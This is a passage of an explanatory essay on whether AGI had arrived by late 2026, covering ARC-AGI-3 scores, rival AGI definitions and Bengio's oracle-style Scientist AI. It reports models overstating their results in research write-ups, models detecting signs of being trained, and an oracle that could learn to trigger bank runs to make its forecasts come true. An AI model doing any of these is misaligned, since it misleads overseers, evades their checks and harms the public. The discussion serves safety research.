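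A claim that serves a commercial interest may still be true, but nobody else can check it without a definition. Within hours of Huang's post, Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she did not believe Astra was AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can yet say whether Astra is AGI.

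Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, confidently predicted that researchers would find a trivial task that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He appears to be right, since even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra made mistakes on about one in thirteen sets of simple problems in Humanity's First Exam. Such failures rule out AGI only if the definition requires a machine to match people at everything.

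People who define AGI by economic value and people who define it by learning speed could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. The dispute over whether AGI has arrived therefore doesn't prove that it hasn't. Huxiu argues that it does, because nobody would dispute the status of a machine that had really reached AGI.

### ARC-AGI-3

Brockman's main numerical evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try the controls to see what they do, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games rely on very basic knowledge, so a well-read player has little advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.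 The test therefore measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player finishes.

To measure human performance, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. Between them, the participants solved every environment. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this leaves out people who gave up, it is a somewhat harder standard than the typical participant's performance.

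ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on unpublished games. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses and six settings for how much it reasons before it acts. Earlier models had barely scored. Claude Opus 4.6 led one ranking with 0.50 percent, according to R&D World, and GPT-5.4 was near zero.

| Reasoning effort | Score with the Provider Adapter | Score with the standard harness | Gap in points |
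|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 96.7% | 35.2% | 61.5 |
| Low | 98.0% | 17.5% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 98.4% | 38.6% | 59.8 |
| High | 99.9% | 54.8% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 98.4% | 59.3% | 39.1 |
| Max | 98.6% | 62.7% | 35.9 |

The two figures most news reports quoted, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting, about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness.

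In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. It developed a shorthand for them, in which "retract10 to2" meant pulling back a mechanism of color 10 to length 2. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations to fit its context window. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and processed 49 percent less text.

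With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, because it thought a machine would need much more trial and error.

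ARC Prize nevertheless wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and their outcomes don't depend on chance, whereas a person starting a new job may face none of these conditions. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, was pleased to see Astra build them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks.

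### Whether the model or the system is on trial

ARC Prize decided to publish both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so its scores can be used to compare models. The adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

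That last requirement is hard to defend in a comparison with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A player who lost every thought between moves, apart from a page of notes, would probably do much worse too. The adapter is closer to the conditions the testers had and to what a customer can use, so 99.9 percent is the better figure for comparing Astra with human players, while 62.7 percent is better for comparing it with a Google model.

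A harness can also give a machine tools that people taking the same test did not have. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For the maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols move, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

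None of the harnesses solves long-term memory storage, the largest gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2025, when GPT-5 scored zero on it. Huxiu notes that Astra does not keep the shorthand it invents for one task and so cannot build on it in the next. A person who spent a week on such games would still remember some of the tricks a month later.

People making these claims can also confuse one model's abilities with another's. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could verify. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of OpenAI's models. The discovery counts if the candidate for AGI is OpenAI's whole collection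 of models, but the claim is then no longer about Astra.

### Tests that nobody gave Astra

Because Brockman and Huang had not chosen a test, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed since 1950. Those results cover reasoning, computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2 percent on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam when it could use tools.

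The Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Astra's published scores also leave out the tests that need a body, including Goertzel's robot student, Nilsson's employment test and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

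The Society also lists the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, a practical test based on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. It generates interactive environments automatically and adjusts to agents of very different speeds and abilities. ARC-AGI-3 also tests how an agent adapts to new environments, but people design its games so that humans can solve them.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a more specific test in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of that year. Brundage, the optimist, put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. They agreed that success would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks fall into three groups:

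- Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without made-up facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
- Four require the most capable people: Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays, Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

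A panel of judges may allow some tailoring, up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, but ten separate systems would not count. The bet leaves out robotics.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had done any of the ten tasks. This is limited evidence that AI can't do them, because someone has to attempt each task and the judges have to rule on it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it could do the video-game task, though the test's games are simpler than most commercial ones. The mathematical task, translating proofs from twenty papers in different fields without a single failure, also looks achievable, because AI systems wrote much longer formal proofs in 2026.

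The pass mark of eight is too high for a test of typical human ability. A machine that did everything in the first two groups would score six points and still need two achievements that only the most capable people manage. Forrester likewise objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than AGI. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, but a machine that failed could still match nearly everyone alive.

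### Strengths and weaknesses in December 2026

The September claims are already about an outdated model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Fable scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, compared with 169 for the original Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. Scores have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equals roughly four months of progress.

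The best results of the year were in mathematics. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that no one had proved before. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof shows superhuman ability at one kind of work, with guidance from a specialist.

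Results on less spectacular research work are more mixed. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The tasks are realistic because they come from OpenAI's own research, but staff chose which ones to hand over and may have kept back work they expected the agents to get wrong.

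Models did much worse when they had to come up with an idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of what the models of December could invent.

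Results on office work fall in between. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes a task. OpenAI reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes a task. Astra scored lower on two other tests of practical work, with 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

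Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent and approved employees' time off without accounting for who would cover for them, and the shop lost $62,000 in four months. The rent and staffing problems are better evidence of poor judgment than the loss, because most competent managers would have noticed them, whereas many shops with human owners also lose money at first.

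Reliability is the weakness that matters most for work of this kind. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone on tasks of up to 12 hours if a 50 percent chance of success is good enough, but only 70 minutes if the chance must be 80 percent. Researchers usually fit such results with an S-shaped curve, on which each doubling of a task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β* log₂(*h* / *t*).

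Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* is the length at which the chance is 50 percent. Huxiu's two figures give a *β* of about 0.41. If the same curve held beyond those two points, Astra could reach 90 percent only on tasks of up to 18 minutes, and 95 percent on tasks of about 5 minutes. These are extrapolations from only two points. Claiming that Astra is less reliable than a person would also require people's success rates on the same tasks, since people fail at long tasks too.

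*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) offers a general account of such results. It calls AI intelligence "strange" because AI combines superhuman and subhuman ability, sometimes within a single domain, and argues that no single scale can capture this mixture without arbitrary choices. If this is right, there is no single point at which machines become "human-level", since a machine can surpass people at proving theorems years before it can be trusted to pay the rent.

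### The argument that AGI is already here

Some researchers had announced AGI well before Astra. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of it, and that people would recognize this decades later. They admitted that the models invented citations, repeated biases from their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but did not think these flaws disqualified the models.

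Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, still holds this view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that doing the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can then do almost anything people ask. In humans, language is more separate from other abilities, and people who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and other abilities.

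Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared the claim to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Much of this disagreement comes from different standards for how well a system must perform. For Agüera y Arcas, a system can be general even if it does many things badly. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots "Emerging", accepting that their abilities were broad but not that they performed at the level of a skilled adult.

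A stronger version appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) begin with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They require breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. They do not require perfection or the ability to do everything, since no human has either, and they do not require an intelligent being to work like a human or surpass one.

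Chen and colleagues present their evidence in three tiers. A university news article by Erika Johnson describes the first as basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second as expert performance such as gold medals in academic olympiads, and the third as revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models had reached the first two. They add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, usually after a short conversation.

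That last point is less fair than it seems, because Ernest Davis's warning about exams also applies to conversations. We can infer less from them about a machine than about a person, so a machine has to demonstrate more abilities directly.

Several philosophers objected in comments on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Intelligence in his sense depends on how a system produces its answers, so his example doesn't count against a definition of AGI that only concerns what a system can do. Examiners still need to be sure, though, that a high score reflects more than stored answers. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human tasks but dismiss the demand for a body as biased toward humans, even though some human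 tasks involve controlling a body.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that Chen and colleagues mistake success on benchmarks for real flexibility and have quietly redefined AGI. In their view, the original definitions required systems to be robust, cope with new situations and pursue goals on their own. This fairly describes Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition, but Gubrud's earlier one required only a machine that could take over work that needs a human mind.

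Some of their evidence is now less convincing. They discounted AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics because those problems were often obscure and the methods mostly recombined known techniques. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, so the first objection does not apply to it. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, but that gain depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

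Three of the critics' objections have to do with learning and reliability.

**Data efficiency.** Children learn words from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading much less. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a year. That argument works for skills a system already has, but not for a job in which the employee must keep learning new things, since an employer can't supply ten years of examples of each new procedure. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to this kind of learning, and Astra needed less experience there than people did. The objection still applies to how models learn in training, but it is much weaker for what a trained model can learn in a few hours.

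**Continual learning.** The skills Astra learns during a task fade when the task ends. Chen and colleagues complain that industry demands instant learning, which nobody expects of a person. But employers do expect people to get better at a job over several months. Critics therefore have their strongest case under a definition that includes learning among the human abilities, unless notes and stored files turn out to work as well.

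**Reliability.** Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and assert them with confidence. One reader of Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers to doubt. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this reply. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give firm answers. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test suggest that newer models still had this problem. A human-level error rate would be easier to tolerate in a machine that could also recognize when to ask for help as well as a person can.

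Chen and colleagues make a good case that a system can be generally intelligent without being perfect or human-like. But the definition they start from requires a system to do almost all human cognitive tasks, and they do not show that the models of early 2026 could do this. The olympiad medals and PhD-level problems they cite cover a small and unusually well-documented part of what people do.

### A framework for judging claims

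Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June, proposes a way to judge the definitions before judging the machines. The framework, called DAF-AGI, is meant for a government or other institution that has to decide whether a definition is fit to serve as a public standard. It asks five questions about each one:

1. Could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
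2. Does it require breadth across very different domains, fixed before anyone sees the machine's scores?
3. Does it say whether the machine must set its own goals?
4. Does it specify the standard or the group of people for comparison?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

Each answer gets a rating of low, partial or high, with a written reason. The framework doesn't combine the ratings into a total, because a total would hide the differences the framework is meant to show. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the rule.

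Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by what they measure, plus a sixth position that rejects any single definition. The ratings apply to one example of each.

| Family | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear on comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
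| Levels of capability (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning skills (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No single definition | Low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Aguilera Briones applies the families to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the first family supports it, and only if one accepts the choice of tasks. The economic family cannot settle it without evidence that machines are replacing workers. The other three measures do not support it, and the sixth position does not give a yes-or-no answer. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the "well-educated adult" from Hendrycks and colleagues without their requirement that a machine match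 that adult in every ability.

Those verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the evidence for one of them is now out of date. The claim failed under the learning-efficiency definitions because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra's near-perfect score on that test's successor removes this reason but doesn't reverse the verdict, since ARC Prize says its test is not enough to establish AGI. Each new version of the test also changes what a given score means, which illustrates why this family of definitions was rated only partly stable.

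Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that independent raters still need to try the method. At least one rating looks wrong. Aguilera Briones rates OpenAI's charter only "partial" for clarity about autonomy, saying that its position is implied but unstated, yet the charter's definition begins with "highly autonomous systems". A critic might still object that "highly" is vague, but that isn't the reason given for the rating. The framework also favors definitions that can settle public disputes. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that someone who wanted early warning of danger should weigh the questions differently, since false alarms would matter less.

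The audit is the most useful part for assessing the September claims. OpenAI built Astra, and OpenAI's president judged it to be AGI without any outside body taking part in the decision. Aguilera Briones worries particularly about countries that import definitions from foreign companies, and wants those countries' institutions to be able to challenge and revise the definitions. Huxiu similarly observes that Chinese models are catching up quickly, but that Chinese companies have had no part in defining AGI.

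### Verdicts by definition

In the table, "open" means that the evidence needed for a verdict is missing. The economic definitions show why this is so common. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, as the news site EconoTimes pointed out in October. Employment data cannot yet supply the missing evidence. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, but also a finding that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below expectations.

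| Definition of AGI | Evidence needed | Verdict or gap in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can do nearly any industrial or military work that needs a human mind (Gubrud) | Trials in many kinds of operation, including physical ones | Open. Astra's published scores cover work on a computer |
| Understands and controls itself, and learns to solve unforeseen problems (Goertzel and Pennachin) | Unfamiliar problems, and goals the system sets for itself | Partly met. Astra learns new games, but people usually start its tasks |
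| Open-ended ability through language, despite many errors (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | A wide range of tasks that developers did not train for | Met in 2023, according to its proponents |
| Does almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Expert results in several domains, as its proponents see it | Met by early 2026 on that evidence, which samples few everyday tasks |
| At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues) | Rankings against skilled people across many fields | Open. The "Emerging" ratings of 2023 are out of date |
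| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Tests of every ability, including memory after two days | Not met by GPT-5, at 57 percent. Open for later models |
| Above the human median on ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | The same private tasks for machines and a sample of adults | Open. Five faculties lacked good tests in March |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Results across occupations, with a rule for what counts as "most" | Open |
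| Does every task better and more cheaply than workers (Grace and colleagues) | No remaining task at which people do better | Not met. Models still fall short on practical work and research |
| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | New skills of every kind, with equal experience for people and machines | Met for the games in ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. Open for other skills |
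| Eight of ten demanding tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | A ruling by the judges on each task | Open until the end of 2027. Marcus knew of no passes in September |

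## AGI as an oracle that answers questions

A machine could match a person in knowledge and reasoning yet only answer questions. Nick Bostrom called such a system an oracle in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He contrasted it with a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may take decades to achieve.

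Suppose a city council is worried about floods. An oracle could tell it which streets would flood if the river rose two meters. A genie told to build a barrier would build it and stop. A sovereign with the general aim of keeping the city dry would decide for itself whether to build a barrier, move people or buy land upstream.

Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, but a human-level machine could also take any of these forms. Narrow oracles already exist, and *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the pocket calculator as an example. It also reports Bostrom's view that the three types could ultimately achieve nearly the same things, since each could more or less imitate the others. An oracle that gives the council blueprints for a flood barrier provides much of what a genie would. The types matter because they are different approaches to keeping control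 of the machine.

An oracle answers questions, and a person decides what to do with the answers. That person can ignore an answer, and can check some answers far more easily than find them. Few people could quickly work out which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. *From Superinelligence*, one reader's outline of the chapter, lists checking such answers and putting the same question to several oracles as ways to get some use out of an oracle nobody trusts.

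Forecasts are harder to check. If an oracle gives a bank a 5 percent chance of failing and the bank fails, the forecast may still have been sound. Only a long record can show whether events it rates at 5 percent happen about one time in twenty. According to the same outline, an oracle could also give its operator great power and do little to prevent foolish decisions.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed current plan for an oracle is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing it. According to LawZero's *Research* page, agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, each a matter of degree. LawZero wants a system that is highly intelligent but has very little goal-directedness or means to act.

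In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary language models acquire goals by accident. Developers train them to continue human writing, which is full of people wanting things, and then reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI would use different training data and a different objective.

The first step is to label the data. Software would rewrite each item as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a record that someone said something. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company states that its product is safe, the record would show only that the company said so on a certain date. A novel in which a robot begs not to be switched off would likewise become evidence of what a novelist wrote, rather than a pattern to copy.

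Next, a component called the Explainer would propose statements that might explain those records. When a record reports a claim, one of the proposals must be that the claim is true. The company may have called its product safe because it is safe, because it wanted sales, or both. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain most of the records, since one fact about a product can account for what customers, inspectors and rivals all say about it.

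The main component, the Predictor, then assigns probabilities. It tries to approximate

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context and *D*ₙ is the labeled data. *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data, which might favor simple explanations much as Legg and Hutter's weights favor simple environments.

For example, suppose the prior probability that the product is safe is 70 percent. The company would call a safe product safe 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe 90 percent of the time, so its statement raises the probability only to 71 percent. Suppose an independent laboratory then finds no faults, which would happen 90 percent of the time with a safe product and 20 percent of the time with an unsafe one. This result raises the probability to 92 percent.

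The Predictor can answer a question immediately or reason through the Explainer's proposals first. If a user asks whether a bridge will close next winter, the Predictor might first consider whether the cables are corroded. It might estimate a 30 percent chance of corrosion, an 80 percent chance of closure if the cables are corroded, and a 10 percent chance of closure if they are not. Its answer would then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 percent. The user would see the statement about the cables as well as the number, and could send someone to inspect the cables.

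To keep the Predictor from acquiring goals, Bengio and colleagues say its training must not depend on the effects of its answers. Developers may penalize it for explaining the data badly, but not for forecasts that led to unwelcome events. They may not choose between two finished versions by comparing how they performed after release, because a version could improve its performance by influencing events. Developers may include later events in the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations. This rule will be hard for a business to follow, since customers choose products by their results and developers tend to build on the products that sell.

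Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. Among untrained Predictors with similar overall error, let *R* be the largest fraction that would be dangerous. If training multiplies that fraction by at most *C*, then

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

With an *R* of one in a billion and a *C* of 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but the usefulness of this bound depends mostly on whether *C* and *R* are really small. To suggest that *R* is small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

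They call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors often share a cause. A Predictor that fails to recognize one style of manipulation could misjudge thousands of messages that use it, and the chance of that might be much closer to 1 in 100 than to the tiny figure in the example.

### What LawZero has built so far

As of December 2026, Scientist AI is still mainly a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labeling software must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work. They plan to train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. They suggest that adapting an existing model with labeled data could give some early evidence of whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.

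LawZero has published an experiment on other developers' models, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out some signals or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence was affected. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to tell blanking from noise. Developers have used blanking during training, so a model might be able to notice when someone is training it. This is a reason to worry about existing models, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

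*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not decided what it would eventually sell. That same month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine article from November.

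### Forecasts that make themselves true

People act on what an oracle tells them, so its answers can change the events they describe. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this in 1948 with a bank run. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once, so a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. A forecast of 20 percent or less keeps customers calm, and the bank then has a 5 percent chance of failing. A forecast of 60 percent or more starts a run that raises the chance to 90 percent. The chance rises in a straight line between those two forecasts.

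| Published forecast | Chance of failure once people have read it |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
| 40% | 47.5% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% |

A forecast that the bank will fail with probability *p* is self-confirming if the chance of failure is also *p* once people have read it. Here 5, 33⅓ and 90 percent all qualify. The 33⅓ percent forecast is unstable, because if customers misread it as 35 percent, the chance of failure becomes 37 percent, and repeated updates would drive it up to 90. An oracle will be right whether it publishes 5 or 90 percent, but the bank will probably survive if it publishes 5 and probably fail if it publishes 90.

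This gives a badly trained oracle a reason to influence the events it forecasts. A common scoring rule assigns a penalty of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected penalty is 0.20 for publishing 5 percent and 0.33 for publishing 90 percent, so the calming forecast scores better. But if a run made failure 99 percent likely, publishing 99 percent would have an expected penalty of only 0.06. An oracle trained to minimize this penalty could learn to start bank runs because they are easy to predict.

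Training on fixed data removes that reward, but someone or something must still choose which number to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, their name for ordinary software outside the Predictor. People would write and audit its rules. One rule might be to publish the self-confirming forecast with the least expected harm, which is 5 percent here. That forecast would be accurate, and most customers would welcome it. But the people who wrote the rule would also have made a policy decision by using a forecast to keep a bank open.

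Another reply is to ask the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose a rumor about the bank is already spreading, and without any forecast the chance of failure would be 40 percent. The oracle answers "40 percent". Since this answer does not depend on how anyone reacts to it, the oracle has nothing to gain by steering the outcome. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the forecast describes the wrong world, because the person who asked has read the answer. If the oracle publishes 40 percent, the chance of failure rises to 47.5 percent.

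The objection holds for published forecasts, but the question is still useful. A regulator deciding whether to rescue the bank needs to know what will happen if nobody steps in, and an answer of 40 percent is close to that if the regulator keeps it private. A customer deciding whether to withdraw money needs to know what will happen once other customers have seen the forecast too.

Heitzig's own solution is for the oracle to publish a range. The range should contain every result that readers could bring about by acting on any part of it, and nothing else. More than one range may satisfy this condition, so the oracle must report the smallest and cannot choose among them. When people react more strongly to more alarming forecasts, that range runs from the probability if no forecast were published to the value at which repeated forecasts would stop changing. In the example, a forecast of 40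 percent leads to a probability of 47.5 percent, forecasting that leads to 63 percent, and the next forecast leads to 90 percent, so the oracle would report 40 to 90 percent.

This range leaves out 5 percent, even though that forecast would also have come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-confirming number, but here it would give 5 to 90 percent, which is too wide to be much use to customers. Taking the choice away from the oracle therefore makes its answer either incomplete or less informative, and designers still have to decide which version to use.

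Some questions have no self-confirming number. Suppose a forecast of 50 percent or more would prompt a government rescue that cut the risk to 10 percent, while any lower forecast would leave it at 70 percent. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold publish the number closest to self-confirming, which is just under 50 percent and wrong by about 20 points. Heitzig's method always produces an answer because it gives a range, which can include both outcomes.

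### From answers to actions

Some good answers require experiments. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has been testing "AI scientists", which despite the name are almost the opposite of Scientist AI. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that, together with automated laboratories, form hypotheses, run experiments, study the results and start again. In ARIA's *An AI Scientist benchmark* (2026), a system named Albert tries to discover a set of laws. One part makes initial observations with laboratory tools, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third picks the most useful hypothesis to test next.

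An oracle could do much of this work without touching the equipment. Suppose two explanations of a disease are equally likely. One test would come out positive 90 percent of the time under the first explanation and 10 percent under the second. For another test, the figures are 60 and 40. The oracle can calculate that the first test would leave researchers 90 percent sure which explanation is right, and the second only 60 percent sure. The researchers could then decide whether the better test was safe and affordable and, if so, carry it out. Having people approve each experiment would slow down a clinical trial very little, but it would be a serious handicap in a laboratory where a machine could run a thousand small experiments a day.

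*Superintelligence 15* quotes a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". Even to answer a question, a system must plan what to find out and search a vast number of possible replies for a good one. Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because answering a simple question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

Scientist AI does search, since the Explainer has to find useful statements among countless irrelevant ones. Bengio and colleagues reply that searching for the best explanation of fixed data requires no preference about the future. That distinction is sound in principle, but training might not preserve it. They concede that the network could encode beliefs that it never puts into words, and that a hidden goal could in theory affect its answers. They argue that such a goal would have to appear either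 in the stated explanations or as a pattern of errors, but nobody has yet trained a Predictor on which to check this.

Users can also automate the step from answer to action. A programmer could write a program that runs whatever command an oracle recommends and then prompts it for the next one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system built around their Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and their safety argument does not cover such systems.

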